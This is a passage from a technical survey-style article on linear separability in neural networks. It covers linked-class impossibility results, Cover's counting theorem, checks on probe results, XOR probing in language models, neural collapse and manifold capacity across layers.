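Plain ReLU networks did not exceed 92.8% at any depth, while the ResNets averaged between 96.6% and 98.5% at depths 3 to 8. In the best ReLU run, the smallest distance between the classes fell from 0.83 at the input to zero within two layers, so the network had pushed the rings into each other. In the best ResNet run, that distance dropped to 0.38 and then grew to 3.73, and the rings ended up unlinked.

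These results are consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't explain all of them. The theorem sets the same limit at every depth, so the plain networks' decline towards chance (50%) must come from the difficulty of training deep, narrow networks. GELU networks can unlink the rings, but a typical run scored around 90%, below the best ReLU run.

The theorem rules out only perfect accuracy, so it does not imply a ceiling of 92.8% either. A network can get very close to perfect by misclassifying a thin slice of one ring. *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (Kim, Min and Park, 2023) proves that, for functions with d inputs and one output on a bounded region, width max(d, 2) is enough if the network may make large errors on an arbitrarily small volume. With three inputs, some width-3 ReLU network therefore classifies all but a tiny fraction of the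 rings' volume correctly. Keeping the error small at every point takes width 4. (On unbounded space, even the looser standard requires width d + 1, as *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* (2020) shows.) So 92.8% is the best accuracy that training found, and Ren and Lim describe it as a ceiling under their training protocol.

How much a link reduces accuracy also depends on how much of the data lies near it. Ren and Lim repeated the experiment with two linked spheres in five dimensions and width-5 networks. The best plain ReLU run reached 98.6%, compared with 100% with skip connections. With 50 separate copies of the linked pair, the best plain run fell to 80.2%, while GELU reached 84.8%. Skip connections hardly helped, reaching 80.9%, even though in theory they can perform the same folds.

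### How trained networks simplify shapes

Linking numbers describe how two classes are positioned relative to each other. *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) instead measures the shape of each class by its Betti numbers, which count its connected pieces and its holes of each dimension. A solid ring, for example, has one piece and one hole. The paper reports more than 10,000 experiments on simulated and real data, using networks with perfect training accuracy and almost no errors on new points.

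As the data passed through the layers, the Betti numbers of each class nearly always fell to those of a single blob without holes. In one case, a ReLU network with three units per layer learned to detect five discs in a square. The discs went from 5 separate pieces to 4, then 2, then 1. The first layers mostly changed distances and angles, and later layers simplified the shapes. In shallower networks, most of the simplification happened in the last layers.

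Betti numbers fell faster with ReLU than with tanh. ReLU can collapse a whole region to a point, whereas an invertible tanh layer cannot change Betti numbers in exact arithmetic. The tanh networks changed them anyway, which Naitzat and colleagues attribute to rounding. A computer stores tanh of any large enough number as exactly 1, merging points that should stay distinct. The topological argument against narrow tanh networks therefore doesn't strictly apply to the arithmetic computers use.

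These networks simplified the classes, as measured by Betti numbers, more than a linear readout requires. A plane can separate two classes even when one is a whole ring and the other is in five pieces.

In *Origami in N dimensions*, Keup and Helias (2022) offer an explanation of how ordinary, wider networks make classes separable. They also call it folding, but they mean something closer to creasing a sheet of paper so that part of it rises into an unused dimension, without any two points merging. The crease exposes an inner part of the sheet, so a flat boundary can cut it off. They compare this to the fold-and-cut theorem, by which any shape with straight sides can be cut from a suitably folded sheet of paper with one straight cut. For a disc and a surrounding region, they found that one layer of three ReLU units lets a plane correctly classify all of the inner class and 96.8% of the outer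 one. More units would add creases, and the boundary would follow the circle more closely.

They also found a seven-layer ReLU network of width 2 that solves a sampled disc-and-ring problem. Each layer slices off a piece of the ring and pushes it aside. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which concern a complete ring. A finite sample leaves gaps in the ring, and the disc's region can extend through them. Keup and Helias argue that this method is too inefficient to matter much in real networks.

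One test for creases used a larger network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to recognise poker hands. The data spread into many more dimensions inside the network, as predicted. A useful crease should also make a unit's responses to some class form two distinct clusters, and this happened in many units. Switching off ten units with strong clustering reduced accuracy far more than switching off ten with weak clustering. The evidence is limited because card ranks and suits are discrete and could produce some clustering by themselves.

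### Image classes and wide networks

Ren and Lim also looked for links in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is a point in 3,072 dimensions. They projected the data onto the three directions of greatest variation, connected nearby points of each class into loops, and computed the loops' linking numbers. They did this 11 times, each time with different random alterations of the images. Of the 45 pairs of classes, 27, including deer and dogs, were linked in more than 70% of the runs.

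They then trained image classifiers in which no layer was wider than the input. Without skip connections, the best non-monotone activation scored 90.8% at telling deer from dogs, and the best monotone one scored 89.6%. For frogs and ships, which were rarely linked, the scores were 97.9% and 97.8%. Skip connections removed the difference between the activations. Across all pairs, classes that were linked more consistently also tended to be confused more often, with a correlation of about 0.48.

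This is weak evidence that links make real images hard to classify. As Ren and Lim stress, the study is correlational, and classes that look alike may be harder to classify and also more likely to appear linked. The projection is a bigger problem, because loops that are linked in three dimensions can always be separated in four or more. When Ren and Lim used random projections instead, they found links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, depending on the projection. In the full pixel space, the theorem applies only to linked shapes whose dimensions add up to 3,071, so at least one must have 1,536 dimensions or more. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the full pixel space. If so, the classes may never be linked in this sense.

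The impossibility results still limit plain networks whose layers are no wider than their input. They also limit a narrow part of a wide network if everything has to pass through it and the classes are still linked when they reach it. An autoencoder, for example, compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Suppose the data occupy a flat d-dimensional subspace and contain linked classes. The autoencoder cannot make those classes linearly separable if its first layer compresses them to d units, no later hidden layer is wider, and the activations are monotone. Wider layers before the narrowest one can avoid this obstacle by separating the classes first.

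Transformers have narrow parts too, since each attention head works with vectors much shorter than those in the residual stream. But the residual stream carries the full vector past every head, so a head's width doesn't limit the whole model in this way. In networks without skip connections, adding width is enough to overcome the limit. In one of Ren and Lim's tests, with ten pairs of linked spheres in seven dimensions, ReLU networks of this kind averaged 87.9% accuracy at width 7, 95.4% at width 14 and 99.4% at width 28.

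## Why high dimension makes most labellings separable

Extra width removes the limits on narrow networks, but it also makes separability less informative, because with enough dimensions some hyperplane separates the classes under almost any labelling. Finding one in a wide layer is therefore no evidence that the network has organised its inputs by the concept in the labels.

### Cover's theorem

N points have 2^N possible labellings with two labels. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of these that a hyperplane in d dimensions can realise. It assumes that the points are in general position, which means that no three of them lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to d + 1 on a hyperplane. Random points from a continuous distribution meet this condition with probability 1. The number of separable labellings is then

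L(N, d) = 2 [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and is zero when k is larger than n.

For four points in the plane, this gives 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The arrangement of the points determines only which two are not separable. If the points are the corners of the unit square, those two are XOR and its complement. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, they are the two labellings that give the inner point one label and the other three points the other label.

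Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already proved the result by adding points one at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a shorter version of the argument. (Both count hyperplanes through the origin, so their sums stop one term earlier.) Take a separable labelling of N points and add a new point. The new point can always take at least one of the labels. It can take either if some separating hyperplane passes exactly through it, because a slight shift then puts the point on whichever side we like. A hyperplane that must pass through a fixed point has one degree of freedom less, so it realises only L(N, d − 1) labellings of the old points. Therefore

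L(N + 1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d − 1)

Three points in the plane have 8 separable labellings and three points on a line have 6. Adding these again gives 14, the number for four points in the plane.

Points that are not in general position have fewer separable labellings than the formula gives. The eight corners of a cube, for example, have 104 rather than 128.

The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model, has 4,096 dimensions. The table applies Cover's formulas to a space of that size.

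| Training points | Labellings that are separable | Separable labellings that leave a new point's class open |
|---|---|---|
| 4,097 | all | almost all |
| 8,000 | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| 8,194 | 50% | 98% |
| 8,400 | 1.2% | 94% |
| 12,288 | almost none | 50% |
| 40,960 | almost none | 11% |

Up to 4,097 points, a hyperplane can realise every labelling. The share falls to exactly half at 8,194 and then drops steeply. Cover therefore proposed two points per adjustable weight as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. (People sometimes overstate this. Levin (2026), in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, writes that a hyperplane in 1,000 dimensions can separate virtually any configuration of up to 2,000 points, but at 2,000 the share is only about 52%.)

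The last column shows how often separable training data leave a new point's class open, meaning that one separating hyperplane puts the point in the first class and another puts it in the second. With 8,194 training points and random labels, this happens for 98% of separable labellings, so fitting the training set is almost never enough to determine the next input's class. Cover pointed out that his calculation leaves out two things that help in practice: real points cluster by category, and training methods tend to put the hyperplane midway between the classes.

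When there are many more points than dimensions, the theorem implies that separability is evidence of structure in the data. Each pair of digits in the MNIST training set has about 12,000 images in 784 dimensions, far more than the capacity of 1,570. A random labelling of that many images would almost never be separable, so the separability that Hajnal found in 38 pairs must come from real regularities in the images.

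### Separation by random layers and of random labels

Cover's theorem concerns finite sets. In *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) prove that a single untrained layer can also separate classes with infinitely many points. Each of the two classes is an r-dimensional subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the origin, and the two meet only at the origin. No hyperplane separates them at the input, because each class contains −x for every point x in it, so both convex hulls contain the origin.

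Unit i of the layer computes (wᵢ·x)², where the entries of wᵢ are independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. A weighted sum of enough such squares can equal any quadratic function of x. One of these functions is the squared distance from x to the second subspace minus its squared distance to the first, which is positive on the first class and negative on the second. The theorem says that a width of order

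(r³ / sin²θ) · log(r/δ)

is enough with probability at least 1 − δ, where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. The dimension of the input space does not appear. Earlier guarantees for random ReLU layers covered classes of any shape, but they required widths that grew exponentially. In experiments on subspaces, ReLU layers needed about the same width as squaring layers.

Xu and colleagues suggest that about a thousand units would be enough for the image classes of CIFAR-10, which lie close to subspaces. This looks optimistic because, by their own measurement, 60 to 120 directions account for 99% of the norm of most classes' data, and 60³ is already 216,000.

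Training can separate classes whose members have nothing in common. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained standard image classifiers on them. The networks reached perfect accuracy on the training set but did no better than chance on new images. Their last hidden layers must therefore have made every pair of the ten random classes linearly separable.

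Language models' representations are usually separable too, on the small data sets that researchers use for probing. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took six data sets with two classes each and trained a linear classifier on each of 28 layers. The classifier made no mistakes on the training set in 152 of the 168 cases. Some training runs did not converge, so the true number of separable cases is probably higher, and Gao and colleagues treat the count only as a diagnostic.

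This count is a poor guide to accuracy on new examples, as two of the data sets show. One contains true and false statements about cities, and the other, HateXplain, is a benchmark for detecting hate speech. Both were separable in 26 of the 28 layers, but on new examples, accuracy in the best layers of six language models was 99% to 100% for the city statements and only 74% to 79% for HateXplain.

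### Checks on a probe's result

Measuring accuracy on new, held-out inputs rules out separations that exist only because the training set is small. It also helps in choosing among the many hyperplanes that fit the training set. When that set is separable, a logistic probe without a penalty on its weights has no best solution, because scaling up the weights of a separating hyperplane always lowers the loss. Gao and colleagues added a penalty and set its strength using accuracy on separate validation data. This raised test accuracy at the best layer by about 3 percentage points on average compared with a fixed penalty.

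A probe can still reach high held-out accuracy by using something other than the intended concept. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses probes meant to detect whether a language model saw certain texts during training. On several standard data sets, a classifier with no access to the model also does well. The texts the model saw are older than the others, so the two groups differ in topic and style. A probe on the model's representations can use the same differences, and testing it on new texts from the same two groups will not reveal this.

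The margin, the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest point, helps to distinguish classes that form well-separated clusters from classes that a hyperplane barely separates. Suppose 4,096 points each lie at distance 1 from the origin along a different axis. A hyperplane can realise every labelling of them, but if half the points have each label, the margin is at most 1/√4096, or about 0.016. If each class instead forms a tight cluster around a different one of these points, the margin is about 0.71. Doubling every representation doubles the margin, so it is meaningful only relative to the scale of the data. One way to judge it is to compare it with the margin the same points allow when their labels are shuffled.

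John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check in 2019, which they called a control task. If a probe predicts each word's part of speech from its representation, the control task is to train the same kind of probe on labels chosen by a coin toss for each word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" might always get label 1 and "run" always label 0. The probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. Memorising also works on held-out sentences, because they contain many of the same words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High selectivity shows that the real labels were easier to learn than arbitrary ones, so the accuracy is not just a product of the probe's capacity to memorise. Accuracy and selectivity can favour different layers. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate for parts of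 speech than probes on the second, but much less selective.

Braun extends this idea by requiring a probe to beat both shuffled labels and a baseline built from surface differences between the texts. Controls are also estimates, so the comparison has to include their error. One test for leaked training data gave p = 0.0075, which would normally count as significant, but p rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty in the baseline.

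Finally, the same probe can run on an untrained copy of the network. This shows how much separability comes from the inputs and the architecture, without any learning. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, made this comparison with a measure that also registers partial separation. For a target class A and the remaining points B, they define

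s(A, B) = 1 − m/|A|

where m is the smallest number of points of B in any half-space that contains all of A. (A half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, including the hyperplane itself.) The value is 1 exactly when the classes are linearly separable. XOR scores ½, because a half-plane that contains both points of one class can exclude only one of the other two. The measure is directional, since s(A, B) and s(B, A) can differ, and it becomes negative when more points of B intrude than A contains.

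Linear maps that keep all points distinct do not change s, even if they lead into a wider space, because the points still lie on a flat slice of it. Only the activation function can change s, by moving points off that slice. Wei and colleagues measured this in an image transformer with 200 classes, testing each class against all the others on the training set. Their search finds a lower bound on s, so it can prove that a class is separable but not that it is inseparable. After the activation in the first block, it certified about 65 classes as separable in the untrained network and 177 in the trained one. In later blocks of the untrained network, where the weights were still random, it certified between 99 and 111 classes, more than half the trained network's 177.

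### The XOR of unrelated features

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks described a result that is hard to explain even with these checks. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that when two features are linearly decodable in a language model, their XOR often is too. Marks thought this was absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but they supported Shah's suggestion.

Marks used statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on the representation of the final full stop in the middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B. One probe had to predict whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. With about 2,400 training statements in 5,120 dimensions, a probe could be expected to fit any labels perfectly on the training set. But this probe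 was also almost perfect on held-out statements. Marks found the same for other pairs of features, including one that combined the words "true" and "banana" at the end of random text.

This is surprising because one direction for each of two features isn't enough to make their XOR separable, as the unit square shows. The network needs another direction for this XOR, but has no obvious use for it. If XORs of XORs were also separable, n features would require about 2ⁿ directions.

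It also conflicts with how probes usually behave. Let A and B be +1 when a feature is true and −1 when it is false, so that their XOR is −AB. If we train a probe for A only on inputs where B is false, −AB equals A. If both directions are equally strong, the probe weights them equally and computes A − AB. On inputs where B is true, the two terms cancel and the probe performs at chance. Probes should therefore fail whenever some unrelated feature changes between training and testing, but they often don't. In Marks's data, a truth probe he trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, although one trained on plain statements worked less well on negated ones.

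Weaker XOR directions could reconcile these findings. In Marks's data, the two original features lay along the first and third directions of greatest variation, and their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards. If A's direction is s times as strong as the XOR's, a probe that weights each direction by its strength computes s²A − AB. When B becomes true, this equals (s² − 1)A, so for any s above 1 the probe still gives the right answer, but with less confidence.

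There are several proposals for where the XOR direction comes from:

- **Random computation.** Many nonlinear steps might produce the XOR by accident. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights within each of the model's matrices. The words "Alice" and "not" were still decodable, but the XOR probe did no better than 75%, which a probe for "Alice or not" gets anyway by being right about three of the four combinations. In small random networks, Fabien Roger found that the XOR did become decodable if the input contained many copies of each feature.
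- **Interference.** The model may compute one feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because both compete for the same attention head. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a small systematic difference is enough for a probe.
- **Other features.** The model may have many useful features that each correlate weakly with some combination of the two, and a probe could add them up. Marks thought this the most likely explanation, though he doubted that there would be enough such features for two random words.
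- **Usefulness.** Shah pointed out that handling "not" correctly requires something like an XOR. A model might also compute many combinations early on because it cannot yet tell which ones later layers will need. This would explain the first pair better than "true" and "banana".

It is unclear how general the effect is. Another researcher tried the names "Alice" and "Bob" with positive and negative Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes for the single features exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, which is what a simple "or" would score. Marks's features were mostly prominent words in short, repetitive texts, so his results do not establish that the effect holds for arbitrary pairs of features.

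Even so, the "Alice" and "not" example is a problem for anyone who takes a probe as evidence of a concept. The probe's held-out accuracy was almost perfect, and the network with shuffled weights did not reproduce it, yet there is no reason to think that the model has a concept of "either from Alice or negated, but not both". The same problem affects more interesting probes. Suppose a model reads a film review followed by a claim that the review is positive or negative, and a probe predicts whether the claim is correct. The probe could be computing the XOR of "the review contains 'awful'" and "the claim contains 'positive'", which would often be right even if the model had no representation of truth. To rule this out, researchers have to test the probe on inputs where the word combination and the concept give different answers, or find out whether the model uses the probe's direction.

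## How separability changes from layer to layer in trained networks

A single probe result is hard to interpret, as the XOR of "Alice" and "not" showed. Comparing the layers of one network is more informative, because the inputs and labels stay the same and only the representations change. In image classifiers, the output classes usually become easier to separate up to the last layer, but in language models many features are easiest to decode from the middle layers.

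### Probes at every layer

Alain and Bengio placed a linear probe after each of the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and trained it to predict which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes an image belongs to. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of validation images. The error was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. The network was trained only to improve its final output, so the steady fall in error from block to block is a by-product of that training.

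Some of the fall in probe error could come from width, because the probes received one number per channel and the number of channels grows with depth, from 256 to 2,048. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

The probes improve at later layers because the network puts information about the class into a form that a hyperplane can use. Later layers cannot contain more of this information than earlier ones, since each layer computes its output only from the layer before. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between the amount of information and its form by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file in hexadecimal. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the lion quickly.

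Some of the increase in linear separability happens without training. In a small network for MNIST digits, random weights alone reduced a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first ReLU. After training, the error fell at almost every step through the network.

Separability also increases during training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, measure it by pairing each point in one class with each point in the other and finding the largest share of pairs that a single direction puts in the right order. This share is 1 for linearly separable classes and ½ for XOR. They state a theorem that training accuracy rises exactly when the hidden layer's separability does, if the readout is always the best one for that layer. They report the same pattern in eight kinds of network, including vision transformers.

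The theorem is less informative than it seems, because it is true by definition if separability means the best accuracy a linear readout can reach, and only approximately true for the measure based on pairs. Suppose a layer with one unit puts ten points in the order ABBBBBAAAA. The best threshold classifies nine correctly, and 20 of the 25 pairs are in the right order. In the order BBBABABAAA, the best threshold classifies eight correctly, although 22 pairs are in the right order.

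### Separable classes and clustered classes

Classes can become linearly separable long before they form distinct clusters. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis completed in 2022, Doimo (2025) compared separability and clustering in ResNet152 and a vision transformer, using 90,000 images from 300 ImageNet classes. In both networks, probe accuracy rose almost linearly with depth before levelling off. Accuracy at distinguishing animals from objects levelled off first, around layer 124 of ResNet152 and block 11 of the transformer. Accuracy on the 300 classes peaked later, at the end of ResNet152 and around block 18 of the transformer.

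Early in ResNet152, the images formed one diffuse cloud. Two clusters, one mostly of animals and one mostly of objects, appeared around layer 97, and clusters for individual classes appeared only around layer 140. Doimo also measured the share of each image's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its class. This share rose from 20% at layer 145 to 83% at layer 153, so most of the clustering happened within a few layers. In the transformer, clusters began to form in the middle layers and grew more gradually. A probe can find a boundary between classes even when there is no gap between them, because it is trained on the class labels.

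A common measure of clustering is the ratio

D = (variance within classes) / (variance between class means)

Hangfeng He and Weijie Su found that in many well-trained networks, each layer reduces D by about the same factor. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that D falls by at least a fixed factor at each layer in certain trained networks without activation functions. Linear layers cannot make inseparable classes separable, so this result shows that D can fall a great deal while linear separability stays the same.

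*Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that networks can fit their training data perfectly while differing widely in how much each layer improves class separation. When nonlinearity is strong and training has little randomness, for example because of a low learning rate or large batches, most of the improvement happens in the later layers. More randomness can spread it more evenly across layers.

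### Neural collapse

In the last hidden layer, training can go far beyond separating the classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network already classifies essentially all its training examples correctly. They found four changes, which they call neural collapse:

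1. The representations of each class shrink towards their mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
3. The readout's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
4. The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The number of classes C determines the angle. If u₁, …, u_C are unit vectors that point from the overall mean to the class means, they add up to zero when the lengths are equal. Squaring the sum gives

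0 = |u₁ + … + u_C|² = C + C(C − 1) cos θ

so cos θ = −1/(C − 1). The angle is 120° for three classes, about 96° for ten, and just over 90° for a thousand.

Two linearly separable classes can be large and irregular, but under full collapse each class is a single point. Every grouping of the classes also becomes linearly separable, so a collapsed digit classifier can separate even digits from odd ones, unlike the classifier with the ten-sided polygon. The sum of the five even digits' unit vectors gives a direction along which each even digit scores 1 − 4/9 = 5/9 and each odd digit scores −5/9. The same calculation works for any other five digits, so separating even from odd is not evidence that the network has learned about parity.

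Papyan and colleagues found this pattern after training 480 networks from three families of image classifiers on seven data sets, each with the same number of examples per class. Accuracy on new images also improved during this phase, but collapse is not a reliable sign of good generalisation. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that a ResNet18 that collapsed on its CIFAR-10 training images did not collapse on test images. In several of their settings, more collapse in training went with worse results on new images or new tasks. Tomer Galanti and colleagues reported in 2021 that collapse carries over to new examples and even to new classes, so the evidence is mixed.

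### What survives the collapse

If the points of a class really merged, the last layer would contain only the class. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by grouping the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and training a ResNet-18 to predict only the pair. By the usual measures, its last-layer representations collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

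To measure how much of the distinction between the original classes had survived, Yang and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm that split each of the five groups in two. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the ten resulting clusters from the representations. It reached 93% accuracy on the ten original classes in the test set, about as high as a network trained on all ten labels. This result partly depended on assuming two classes per group and choosing the best match between clusters and class names, but neither the network nor the clustering algorithm used the ten labels.

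The small clusters were still present after 1,000 passes through the training data. They were less distinct when the merged classes were similar. In a network trained on CIFAR-100's broad categories, for example, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together but were separate from buses and trains. The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks.

The last layer can therefore keep distinctions that the training labels never rewarded, and a linear probe can find them even when the network's representations look almost completely collapsed.

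### Why language models do not collapse

Full collapse is undesirable in next-token prediction. If every context followed by "Paris" had the same representation, the model would give each alternative, such as "London" or "Rome", the same probability in all of them, even though it is much more plausible in some than in others.

Abrahao (2026) proves in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that, for categories of two tokens, the representations within a category must vary more when the context reveals more about which of the two comes next. The general case is still a conjecture. In 13 of 14 language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, 79% to 91% of the variance near the output was between contexts with the same next token, and only 4% to 12% was between broad categories of tokens. In the other model, GPT-2 XL, whose geometry is unusual, the first figure was 69%.

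As the Pythia models trained, these categories first became more distinct and then less so. The categories' share of the variance peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand training steps and fell to between 5% and 7% by the middle of training, then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. The models' predictions improved throughout.

Abrahao also points out that some reports of collapse, including an earlier version of his own paper, wrongly used an average cosine near −1/(C − 1) as evidence of equal angles. The calculation above gives that average for any centred vectors of equal length, however unequal their angles are. Evidence of equal angles has to come from the spread of the individual angles, and Papyan and colleagues did check that the angles became more equal.

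### Object manifolds and their capacity

Probe accuracy doesn't show which geometric changes make classes easier to separate. A theory from statistical physics addresses this by studying object manifolds. An object manifold is the set of representations of all inputs in one class, such as all photographs of dogs. If P manifolds in N dimensions are each given a random label, +1 or −1, a hyperplane can usually separate the two groups when P/N is small but usually cannot when it is large. The manifold capacity is the value of P/N at which half of the labellings are separable.

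If each manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2, as Cover's theorem implies. If each is a random collection of M points, the capacity is only 2/M, because all M points must be on the same side. Real classes fall between these extremes, depending on three properties:

- **Radius** is the size of a manifold relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Smaller manifolds behave more like points.
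- **Dimension** is the effective number of directions in which a manifold varies.
- **Correlation** measures how closely the manifolds' centres line up. Centres that bunch together are harder to divide in arbitrary ways.

The effect of dimension is easy to calculate in an extreme case. Suppose each manifold extends without limit in D random directions. A hyperplane can keep the whole manifold on one side only if it runs parallel to all D of them. For P manifolds, this uses up PD dimensions and leaves N − PD in which to separate P points. At two points per dimension, P = 2(N − PD), so the capacity is

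P/N = 1/(D + ½)

Halving the dimension D from 40 to 20 roughly doubles the capacity, from 0.025 to 0.049. In AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, the average dimension for the images with the highest class scores falls from more than 40 in the early layers to about 20 in the last, while the radius falls from just above 1 to about 0.8. The centres also become less correlated. These changes increase capacity, mostly in the final layers. An untrained copy of the network shows almost no improvement.

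In speech networks, separability can also fall with depth for categories the task does not require. Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, recorded a network's responses to 50 words, each spoken by 50 people. In a network trained to recognise words, capacity for words rose through the layers. When they grouped the same kind of recordings by speaker, capacity fell with depth and ended below that of an untrained network. A network trained to recognise speakers showed the opposite pattern.

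### Capacity while a language model reasons

Separability can also change from one token to the next. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) tested Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open-weight language model, on logical expressions with 31 operations to evaluate one at a time. The model got 99% of the answers right when it wrote out the steps and 59% when it had to answer immediately.

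At each step, researchers grouped the model's representations of 256 expressions by whether a particular operation was true or false. They calculated the smallest number of dimensions that a random projection needs to keep the two groups separable. Fewer dimensions mean higher capacity. Capacity for an operation's result peaked just before the model wrote that result, then fell almost to the level expected by chance. It rose again, though less, when a later operation needed the result. But a trained probe's accuracy stayed above 90% while the model worked through the next two operations.

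The second peak still appeared when Chun and colleagues made the model replace its written working with asterisks, so it seems to reflect the computation itself rather than preparation to write the earlier result again. They found a similar pattern in two other models and in a task about applicants' eligibility, written in ordinary prose.

Chun and colleagues interpret high capacity as making a result ready for use, while probe accuracy shows only that the model retains it. This fits the timing, but the experiment doesn't show that the model needs high capacity to use a result. Capacity could also fall because the representations vary in new ways once the model starts the next operation. All the tasks had a fixed sequence of small decisions, and the researchers haven't tested open-ended reasoning or models with 70 billion parameters or more.

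### Networks trained without class labels

Classes often become separable even when a network isn't trained to label them. Stephenson and colleagues also studied Deep Speech 2, which learns to transcribe speech as letters and never receives whole words as labels. Its capacity for both words and parts of speech still rose with depth.

A popular way to train image networks is to make them give similar representations to altered versions of the same picture, such as a crop or a mirror image. Wang (2025), in *On Linear Separation Capacity of Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, explains why this can make classes linearly separable. Wang models each class as a smooth d-dimensional surface. The alterations move a point in some directions along its surface, but never onto another surface, and they leave the other d_s dimensions unchanged.

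With n unlabelled examples and no alterations, learning a linearly separable representation requires a gap between the classes of at least about

(log n / n)^(1/d)

If the classes are much closer than this, no method can reliably tell whether the data come from one surface or two. With alterations, d_s replaces d in the formula. For a million examples, reducing the dimension from 10 to 5 lowers the formula's value from 0.33 to 0.11, so the method can separate classes that are closer together. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these numbers only indicate the scale. Once the representation is separable, a few labelled examples are enough to train an accurate linear classifier.

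The result depends on the alterations never changing an image's class. Whoever chooses the alterations therefore supplies some of the knowledge that labels would otherwise provide, such as that a mirrored dog is still a dog. The theorem also applies only to a particular algorithm and doesn't cover every network trained this way.

Image GPT is a transformer that learns, without class labels, to generate images by predicting their pixels in sequence. Doimo found that its middle layers nevertheless group images by class. In a test with 300 classes, 35% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours at layer 20 shared its class, almost as many as at the output of AlexNet, which was trained with labels. The share then declined to zero at the end of the network.

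### The peak in the middle of language models

Language models show a similar rise and fall. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's output as a summary of a text and tested it on 32 tasks, including classification, clustering and ranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by an average of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. This held for transformers and for Mamba, which has a different architecture. Clustering and ranking depend on distances between points, so these scores only partly measure linear separability.

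*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists several studies in which linear probes work best in the middle layers, including probes for sentiment and political perspective. In one 28-layer model, the fifteenth layer was best for a group of features that included sycophancy and refusal. The accuracy of probes for truth also depends on the layer. For dates and places, probe accuracy stops improving about halfway through the network.

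The rise in the early layers is easier to explain than the later decline, because attention brings information from the rest of the text into the vector at each position. That vector can therefore gain information with depth, unlike a whole layer of an image classifier.

One likely reason for the decline is that the last layers specialise in producing the next token, and a text's general sentiment or political slant may matter little for that task. Similar specialisation would also explain the decline in Image GPT, whose last layers have to predict pixels, and the loss of speaker identity in speech networks. Separability does not decline in ResNet-50, because the probe's labels are the classes that the network has to output.

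Comparisons between languages support this explanation. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study of multilingual models in which the representations of different languages became more alike until about three-quarters of the way through the network, and then less alike. The first and last layers may therefore deal mostly with the words of a particular language, and the middle layers with meaning. The evidence is correlational, but we would expect this pattern if a model has to turn a shared meaning back into words of one language.

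Skean and colleagues emphasise compression instead. In models that predict the next token, middle-layer representations spread over fewer directions. They suggest that these layers discard noise while keeping enough useful information. However, middle layers also outperform the last one in BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, where compression changes much less, so this advantage does not require a strong bottleneck.

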